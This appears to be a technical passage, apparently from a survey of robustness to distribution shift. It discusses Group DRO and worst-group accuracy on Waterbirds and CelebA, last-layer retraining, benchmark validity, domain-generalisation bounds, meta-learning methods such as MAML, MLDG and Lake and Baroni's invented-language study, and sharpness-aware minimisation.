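Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test the method. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images in four groups.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
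| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but always wrong in the two small groups. Researchers therefore usually measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with each objective. They compared standard settings with two ways of stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One raised the coefficient of the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1.0, and the other ended training after a single pass through the data.

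| Setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

*Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.*

With the standard settings, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network with a loss close to zero on every example nearly minimises both the average loss and the highest group loss, so the two objectives no longer distinguish between such networks. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, both methods scored 41.1%. Good performance on the rare group in training did not carry over to new images of it.

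Regularisation, here the weight penalty or early stopping, narrows that gap. It also forces the network to make some errors in training, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM, the errors fall mainly on the 56 waterbirds on land, because they are only 1.2% of the data and add little to the average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group, so errors on these birds count however small the group is.

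The regularised rows exaggerate the benefit, because regularisation made ERM much worse. When each method used its own best settings, which is a fairer comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, a blond-hair recognition task in which blond men are rare, the figures were 47.8% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, where a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, they were 66.4% and 77.7%. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower with Group DRO.

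Sagawa and colleagues also tried correcting for the fact that small groups are easier to memorise. They added a term to each group's loss that depends on its number of examples $n_g$:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\left[\hat R_g(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right]$$

With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. With the strong weight penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

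### Balancing the groups

A simpler method samples every group equally often during training and minimises the average loss. In Waterbirds, this makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that this method reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, closing most of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, lower than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

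Fixed weights correct for how often each group appears, but some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group DRO keeps adjusting the weights in response to each group's loss. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, the Group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss for some set of fixed weights. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a small non-convex example in which the lowest possible worst-group loss is 0.6, but minimising the loss with any fixed weights gives a worst-group loss of 1.0.

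Engineers can also throw data away until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, that leaves at most 224 of 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless found that balancing classes or groups, by discarding or reweighting examples, matched the best methods of the time (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). Balancing was also faster and had no extra settings to tune.

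*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. When extreme examples are fairly common, a large group contains more of them, and they can push the boundary towards the small groups. Discarding data until the groups are the same size removes this effect. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but their last layer is usually a linear classifier too.

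Other methods don't need group labels for the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely members of rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) finds rare examples in a similar way, then trains the features to be less sensitive to the misleading cue. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a small set of examples with group labels to predict the group labels of the rest.

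Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson compared these methods with their own, which retrains only the last layer, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a network has to classify as toxic or not, whichever demographic group they mention.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
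|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Validation set, for tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% |
| Discarding data | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| SSA | Validation set, for training and tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
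| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

*Worst-group accuracy on four datasets.*

Every other method beats ERM by a wide margin on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the better methods differ little from one another. Group DRO leads discarding data most clearly on MultiNLI, by nearly nine points. Its gain over ERM on Waterbirds is either 16 or 28 points, depending on whether the ERM score comes from this comparison (74.9%) or from the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues (63.7%).

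All the successful methods use group labels. Even JTT and CnC use them on a validation set, which engineers hold back from training to choose the settings. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for this choice and much less for the training itself. If nobody has labelled the misleading cue, an engineer may therefore have no good way to choose between a robust network and a fragile one.

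### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network with ERM. It then discards the last layer, keeps the features fixed, and fits a new linear classifier on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. On ImageNet-sized data, this last step takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

This could only work if ERM had already learned useful features of the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

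| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training images for the network in the third row included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network did badly when the background was misleading, but when the background was removed it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds through ERM, but the background had too much influence on its answers.

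Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied many of those features, since it includes birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without pretraining. Each image had an easy digit on top, which was misleading in the test, and a harder picture below, which always matched the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the lower picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. It was much less successful with photographs of cars and trucks, unless the digit did not match the label in at least 1% of the training images.

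So a network trained with ERM often learns the right features even when it barely uses them, but not always. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information in its later layers. They fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

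There is also a limit to how much retraining the last layer can change. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. In one test on images where the two conflicted, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

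Last-layer retraining scores high on Waterbirds partly because it learns from better data. For the validation set, Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training photographs and spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds. By my estimate, this gives about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. Last-layer retraining learns from these images, whereas Group DRO uses them only for tuning. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in a real application the validation set would usually be as lopsided as the training set. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report a later method by Qiu and colleagues that needs no balanced set. It retrains the last layer on held-out training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

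### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

Waterbirds is artificial, and success on it may not carry over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) looked at published scores for 22 methods and found that results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, an image collection with varied contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

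They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they compare how well two networks predict the labels in the worst group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{ERM network})}$$

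A high $K$ means that reweighting the groups helps a lot, which suggests that a spurious correlation is the main problem. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore disagree because the two datasets test different things. MultiNLI has a $K$ of −0.15 and fails the third requirement, although Group DRO's advantage over simple balancing is clearest there.

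Bell and colleagues got almost identical results when they computed $K$ with Group DRO instead of reweighting. This suggests that a low $K$ doesn't simply mean reweighting is the wrong remedy, though it was the wrong remedy on MultiNLI for Sagawa and colleagues.

In their experiments, Group DRO and the simpler methods of reweighting and resampling all had high worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks, with little variation. Resampling beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, usually by a small margin. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed around the world, the two scored 58.8% and 58.7%. Accuracy on this dataset is poor for some regions, but $K$ is low, so methods designed for spurious correlations may not address the main cause.

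### New mixtures and new domains

If a network's true error is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% on any mixture of those groups. This guarantee covers a wildlife reserve where most waterbirds are on land, but not birds photographed at night, because no mixture of the four training groups contains such images. Unlike V-REx, Group DRO does not try to extrapolate beyond such mixtures. Its scores on unseen domains are covered later, in the fair comparisons with ERM.

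The method can still help when the groups are only approximately right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without using the gender labels in training. Instead, they formed 64 groups using a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four others such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the gender labels were used and 37.8% for ERM.

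A worst-case objective can also work on unseen domains if there are enough training domains and both kinds are drawn at random from the same population, such as all the hospitals in a country. Dwork, Hu and Shao calculate how many training domains are needed, assuming that at least one of the available classifiers does reasonably well on all the domains. In their model, the learner picks the classifier whose highest error on any training domain is lowest.

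The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. Here, a classifier is good at a hospital if its error rate there is below 0.2, and bad if it is above 0.3. Two hospitals are "shattered" if the available classifiers include one that is good at both, one that is bad at both, and, for each hospital, one that is good there and bad at the other. A larger set of domains is shattered if every combination of good and bad occurs. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If it is high, success at some hospitals is weak evidence of success at others.

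Dwork and colleagues prove that with $n$ training domains and probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which the chosen classifier is bad is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

This assumes enough examples from each training domain to estimate the errors accurately. A dimension of 5 and a failure rate of 1% would require about 500 domains, ignoring constants and logarithms. There is also a proof that no method can do much better in general. If all the domains are sufficiently similar, the dimension is 1.

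The domain shattering dimension $d$ is never more than about the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, apart from a factor that depends on the gap between "good" and "bad". Any class that can be learned in one domain can therefore be learned across domains, given enough of them. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so this bound is of little practical use for them. The number of domains needed may be far smaller, but engineers would have to know how the domains are related to calculate that number.

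The random draw is also a strong assumption. Well-funded research hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals, and a rural clinic may differ from all the research hospitals. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. No method can then guarantee a low error, because if all the training hospitals are identical, their data may contain no information about a very different clinic.

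A weaker guarantee considers every classifier whose error is acceptable at all the training hospitals, and requires the chosen one to do about as well at the clinic as the worst of these does there. The chosen classifier will therefore work at the clinic if all of them do, but may fail if some of them fail.

For $k$ hospitals and a VC dimension of $d_{\text{VC}}$, this takes roughly $k\,d_{\text{VC}}$ labelled examples, ignoring factors that depend on the desired accuracy. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail at, say, 1% of the hospitals, the number of examples no longer grows with $k$. When the hospitals are a random sample, this reduces the labelling needed for the earlier guarantee, but the number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. In the worst case, labelled examples from the clinic do not reduce the amount of hospital data required until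 there are almost enough of them to train on alone.

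## Does training on simulated shifts teach a network to generalise?

Group DRO and the invariance penalties compare a network's errors on domains it is already learning from. Meta-learning adds a simulated shift to each training step. Engineers set some domains or tasks aside, train the network on the rest, and adjust its weights according to how well it then does on the ones they set aside. This can make a network very good at new cases of the type it was trained on. There is much less evidence that it helps with other types, even in the most successful experiment, where a small network learned to interpret invented languages.

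### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning usually has an inner loop, in which the network learns one task from a few examples, and an outer loop, which changes the network so that the inner loop works better. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task:

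$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

For each task $i$, the inner loop takes a step of size $\alpha$ on a few training examples. The outer loop then measures the loss on other examples of the same task and adjusts the pre-step weights to reduce it.

The best starting weights can be far from those that ordinary training would find. For example, a network might have a single weight $\theta$ and two tasks, whose losses are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$ on both training and test examples. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses and ends at $\theta = 0.9$, while MAML with one gradient step of size 0.1 per task ends at $\theta = 0.1$.

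| Method | Weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| MAML | 0.1 | 3.65 | 0.04 |

One step covers 90% of the distance to the second task's best weight but only 10% of the distance to the first task's. MAML therefore starts near the first task's best weight and uses the inner loop to move towards the second's. Before the step, MAML's loss is eight times higher than that of ordinary training. MAML is useful if engineers will have some labelled examples of the new task, but in domain generalisation they have none.

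### Holding out a domain at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, changed the objective to suit a new domain without any labelled examples. Their method, meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), repeats four steps:

1. Split the training domains into two sets, for example photographs and paintings in one and cartoons in the other.
2. Compute the loss $F$ on the first set and take a trial gradient step.
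3. Compute the loss $G$ on the held-out set, using the weights after the trial step.
4. Go back to the original weights and change them to reduce both losses.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the held-out domains. After training, the network takes no further steps in the new domain.

A first-order approximation makes the objective easier to understand. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, $G(\theta+\delta)\approx G(\theta)+\nabla G(\theta)\cdot\delta$. The trial step is $\delta=-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$, which gives

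$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The first two terms amount to ordinary training on all the domains. The third term lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means the same change of weights improves both sets of domains.

Suppose a network has one weight for shape and one for colour, and the gradient of $F$ is $(-1,-2)$. Increasing either weight would reduce the loss on the first set. In the held-out domain colour is misleading, and the gradient of $G$ is $(-1,2)$. The dot product is $1-4=-3$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the trial step raises the held-out loss by about 0.3. If the first gradient were $(-1,0)$, the step would change only the shape weight and lower the held-out loss by about 0.1.

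This works because colour was already misleading in one of the training domains. On Colored MNIST, however, colour predicts the label well in both training domains. In a simple model that has one weight for each cue and so far uses only shape, the gradients for the colour weight in the two domains are −0.30 and −0.225. Learning to use colour in one domain therefore lowers the loss in the other, so the simulated shift does almost nothing to discourage the use of colour. Training on a shift from 10% to 20% colour swaps does not prepare the network for a domain with 90% swaps.

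The third term also falls close to zero once a large network fits every training example, because both gradients in the product are then close to zero. From then on, MLDG can affect only which of the many well-fitting networks training arrives at. Group DRO has the same weakness.

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS with AlexNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They held out each style in turn.

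| Unseen style | ERM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Cartoons | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Photographs | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| Sketches | 53.1% | 59.0% |
| Average | 67.2% | 70.0% |

The best earlier method averaged 69.2%. With $\alpha$ set to zero, which removes the trial step, MLDG averaged 67.9%, so the trial step seems to account for about two points of its three-point gain. However, Li and colleagues do not report variation between runs on PACS. A variant that directly rewards the cosine similarity of the gradients averaged 68.4%, so agreement between gradients may not be the whole explanation. In later controlled comparisons, MLDG had little or no advantage over ERM.

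The gains were larger in Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole by moving a cart. Six pole lengths were used for training and three others for testing, and the maximum score was 200. Over ten repetitions, MLDG averaged 165 on the unseen lengths. Pooled training, which used all six training lengths without the rehearsal, averaged 97, and its scores varied greatly between repetitions. Training on a single length averaged 134. When the weight of the cart varied too, MLDG scored 171 and pooled training scored 144.

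In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, MLDG and pooled training both failed in 5% of games on unseen hills. MLDG's successful games took 126 steps on average, compared with 141 for pooled training. These shifts are milder than a change from photographs to sketches. For example, when the training pole lengths are chosen at random, about 70% of the unseen lengths lie between the shortest and longest used in training.

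Researchers are still extending MLDG. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, consider domains that differ both in how common each label is and in what each class looks like. They prove that the risk on a held-out domain exceeds the risk on the others by at most

$$\sum_c\big|\pi_{\text{out}}(c)-\pi_{\text{in}}(c)\big|\,R_c\;+\;L\sum_c\pi_{\text{out}}(c)\,W_c$$

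Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of label $c$ in the held-out domain or in the others, $R_c$ is the risk on that class in the other domains, and $W_c$ is the distance between the class's features in the held-out domain and in the others. The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Suppose pneumonia rises from 50% to 90% of scans, and the average losses on ill and healthy patients are 0.1 and 0.2. Both frequencies change by 0.4, so the first sum is $0.4\times0.1+0.4\times0.2=0.12$. A change in label frequencies therefore adds little to the risk of a network that does well on every class.

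The RC-ALIGN method adds a loss to the inner loop that pulls each class's features together across domains. Its reported results are state of the art on standard benchmarks and on collections with many rare classes. The case for RC-ALIGN rests on these results, because the theoretical argument for the added loss is weak. The proven upper limit on the distance between features includes the diameter of the whole feature space, which no such distance can exceed anyway.

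### Adapting to inputs without labels

Other methods let the network adjust when it meets the new domain. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) rehearses this with batches of inputs, each from a single training domain. The network adapts to a batch without its labels and then makes predictions. The outer loop uses the labels to improve both the original weights and the way the network adapts:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_k),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h_\phi(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K)$$

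The function $h_\phi$ computes the adapted weights $\theta'$ from the original weights and the $K$ unlabelled inputs. In one version, a second network summarises the batch, and the classifier receives the summary as an extra input.

Suppose that pneumonia raises the brightness of a scan by 1, and that every scanner adds its own constant. Nobody could diagnose a patient from the brightness of one scan from an unknown scanner. But if half the patients in each batch are ill, the average brightness lies midway between healthy and ill, and the network can learn to compare each scan with the average. At a hospital where nine in ten patients are ill, the average is only 0.1 below the brightness of an ill patient's scan, so a little noise would make the network miss many ill patients. Feature matching also has trouble when label frequencies change.

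Test-time training updates the weights using the new inputs themselves. During training, the network learns the main task together with another that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far a computer has rotated a picture. When a new picture arrives, the network takes a gradient step on the rotation task and then classifies the picture with its updated features. By the approximation used for MLDG, the step changes the classification loss by about

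$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{label}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{rotation}}$$

Test-time training helps if the gradients of the main task and the second task agree, and does harm if they conflict. The basic version has no outer loop to check whether they agree, so engineers have to choose a second task that they expect to be related to the main one.

ARM and test-time training both use unlabelled inputs from the new domain, which ordinary domain generalisation does not allow. ARM needs several inputs from the same domain. Test-time training can work with a single image but requires extra computation for each prediction. If either method scores higher than ERM, the extra information from these inputs may be the reason.

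### Learning invented languages

The strongest results for training on simulated shifts come from a language task. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Lake and Baroni responded in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by training a network specifically to combine known words in new ways.

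They invented a language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. Three of its words are functions.

| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red, red, red |
| blicket | Puts the second colour between two copies of the first | "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green |
| kiki | Swaps the phrases on either side | "dax kiki lug" is blue, red |

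The other four words each stand for one colour, such as "dax" for red. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines two of the functions and means blue, green, red, green. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, so learners had to work out how to use it with the functions.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, they were right 72.5% of the time.

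The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In every episode, the network received up to 14 study examples and a new instruction as one input and had to produce the colours that the instruction called for. The weights stayed fixed within an episode, so the inner loop only processed the examples. The outer loop was ordinary gradient descent across episodes. Since "dax" could mean red in one episode and be a function in the next, the network could not do well by memorising what words meant.

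Without this training, the same type of network learned only from the 14 study examples and got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test data to choose when to stop each run. They report that with the training, the network averaged 92.9% accuracy over ten runs and reached 100% in its best run.

These scores are for the network's most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, the best run scored 82.4%, close to people's 80.7%. The scores are similar partly because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to imitate people, replacing the correct answer with a typical human mistake or other biased response in about 20% of training cases. The mix of errors was less similar, with word-for-word translations making up 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's.

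In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Lake and Baroni trained the network on such guesses. It then gave the people's most common set of answers 65.0% of the time, while 58.6% of the people had given it.

Lake and Baroni also used two existing benchmarks. In SCAN, the network must turn an instruction into the actions it describes, so "walk twice" becomes two walking actions. In COGS, it must turn an English sentence into its logical form. For the training episodes, they mostly kept the benchmarks' sentences and shuffled what the words meant, so that "jump" might mean "walk" in one episode and "run" in another.

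| What is new in the test | Error rate, ordinary training | Error rate, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: combinations with the verb "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS: new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN: longer action sequences | – | 100% |
| COGS: three kinds of new sentence structure | – | 100% |

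In the invented language, the network was right 77.8% of the time on answers longer than those in the study examples, but none of these answers was longer than those in its training. Every episode, including the test, limited answers to eight colours, and the network had practised giving answers longer than the examples it had just received. In SCAN, the test sequences were longer than any in training, so the last two rows do not conflict with the invented-language result.

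Lake and Baroni similarly conclude that meta-learning alone does not prepare a standard network for episodes from outside the training distribution. Their method works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, even if its questions differ from its study examples.

### How new were the test languages?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the test resembled training too closely. Lake and Baroni had generated 200 validation episodes with new languages. If we ignore which word names which rule or colour, 179 of the 200 use a combination of rules that also occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to match them to the words.

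This objection has less force against the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded any training language that would match the one used in that comparison after a change of words and colours. They also tested the network on 26 rules that appeared in none of the training episodes, including one that turned colours $a$ and $b$ into $b\,b\,b\,a\,b\,b\,a\,b$. Accuracy was above 99%, which simple memorisation of whole rules cannot explain.

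The 26 rules were new only in a limited sense, though. They all arranged their arguments in a pattern of eight places, as many training rules did. There are only 256 ways to fill eight places with two colours, so the network had probably been trained on very similar patterns.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested one of the networks that Lake and Baroni had released by changing the number in the rule "repeat three times". All the training rules had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, less reliably for the higher numbers, but not nine times or just once. It couldn't even copy an answer from its study examples if the number of repeats was outside this range.

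A limit on output length might explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four, and these could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised with shorter and longer rules. Together with the success on the 26 rules, these failures suggest that the network had learned to handle new patterns of familiar lengths but had not learned the general idea of a rule that repeats something.

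The network also made errors within the original language. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new instructions and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25. On one instruction that they examined closely, the network gave the intended answer 46% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on which colour the examples showed only on its own. It was 16% when that colour was yellow and 62% when it was green.

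Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling the examples raised the share of intended answers from 46% to 64%, but yellow remained the hardest colour. Some of the unintended answers were defensible, because the instruction can be read in two ways. Woydt and colleagues found errors that were harder to defend, such as confusing a word for "twice" with one for "three times".

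Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new instructions. They expect that people who had practised with other numbers would easily learn to repeat a colour four times, which seems very likely. It is less obvious how well people would do on the longest instructions, since they got about a fifth of the original ones wrong.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that a network's behaviour does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's main question, which was why a mind that can form one thought can always form certain others. Even a network with perfect scores would not explain this. For engineers who only want a network to generalise, the errors matter more than this objection.

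### The same problem one level up

Meta-learning changes what counts as an example. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on the held-out part of task $i$, after any inner-loop learning, the outer loop minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\theta)$$

Training on simulated shifts is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with tasks in place of examples. Just as ERM gives good reason to expect success on new examples from the same distribution, this training gives good reason to expect success on new tasks from the same distribution, but not on tasks from a different one. Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain generalization through meta-learning*, note that the standard formulation draws all tasks from one distribution. They warn that performance can suffer if the tasks are too similar to one another or the new domain is too far from the training domains.

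A network can overfit to its training tasks as well as to individual examples. Lake and Baroni used 100,000 languages, whereas PACS gives engineers three training domains and so only three ways to hold one out. MLDG repeats the same three shifts throughout training, so the network may learn to handle those without getting better at shifts in general. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* suggests that meta-learning does well when there are very many domains, because it can then find knowledge that transfers between tasks.

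Holding out a domain would not have helped in the earlier example of cows and camels. A classifier that uses the sum of the grass and cloud cues works in whichever of the two training countries MLDG holds out, but fails in the new country.

When engineers can generate tasks by computer, as with invented languages or the artificial worlds used to train adaptable agents, they can make as many as they want, but they still have to decide what should vary between tasks. Lake and Baroni knew that SCAN would test a verb in new combinations, so they shuffled the meanings of verbs. This taught the network to treat verbs as interchangeable but gave it no practice with longer sequences.

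Lake and Baroni's network has fixed weights and a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot learn a word that was not in its vocabulary during training. MAML partly avoids this limitation because the network keeps learning on the new task. As an example, Goodale and Mascarenhas cite 2025 work by McCoy and Griffiths, who used MAML to prepare a network on artificial formal languages and then trained it on English. The preparation helped somewhat with more deeply nested sentences, even though all the English words were new. But MAML requires training data from the new task.

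Another option is to make the training tasks much more varied. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that the training of large language models already has key features of meta-learning, since the models get feedback on predicting sequences from very diverse text. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports this connection by showing that meta-learning on related tasks enabled a network to combine known parts as people do, where standard training failed, and that a similar ability emerged in large language models trained on text.

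Goodale and Mascarenhas are sceptical, and point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's language task despite its broad training. That was its best score across several ways of presenting the task, and its score fell to 14% when the examples and questions came in random order. But Lake and Baroni ran this test in 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger language models.

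## Does changing the optimiser or averaging weights help?

Some methods rely on how the loss changes with the weights and use no group or domain labels. Averaging weights from many points in training, or from several runs, raises accuracy on unseen image domains by two or three percentage points. Optimisers that search for flat regions of the loss help less consistently, which is one reason to doubt that flatness explains why averaging works.

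### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Consider a network with one weight $w$ and the training loss

$$L(w)=\min\left\{50w^2,\;\; 0.1+\tfrac12(w-5)^2\right\}$$

This curve has a narrow valley at $w=0$ and a wide one at $w=5$. Suppose data from a new domain shift the whole curve sideways by 0.1 while the network's weight stays the same.

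| Valley | Training loss at the bottom | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wide | 0.1 | 0.105 |

Ordinary training selects the narrow valley, but the wide one has a much lower loss after the data shift. This argument assumes that the new data move the valleys only slightly. On Colored MNIST, reversing the colours raises the loss even at the bottom of the valley for a network that relies on colour, and a wider valley would not prevent this.

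### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned flatness into a training objective. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+\epsilon)$$

SAM also adds the usual penalty on large weights. With $\rho=0.1$, its objective is lower at the bottom of the wide valley (0.105) than at the bottom of the narrow one (0.5).

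Finding the exact maximum at every update would take too long. SAM approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w+\hat\epsilon$ with $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to $w$, and use that gradient for the update: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$.

Suppose the weight is at 0.01, almost at the bottom of the narrow valley, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. The gradient is 1, so an ordinary step would end exactly at the bottom. SAM instead moves uphill to 0.11, computes the gradient there, which is 11, and steps from 0.01 to −0.10. The next update takes the weight to 0.10, and it keeps bouncing between −0.10 and 0.10, where the loss is 0.5. In the wide valley, the same procedure settles within about 0.001 of the bottom. In a real network, such bouncing could carry the weights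 out of a narrow valley.

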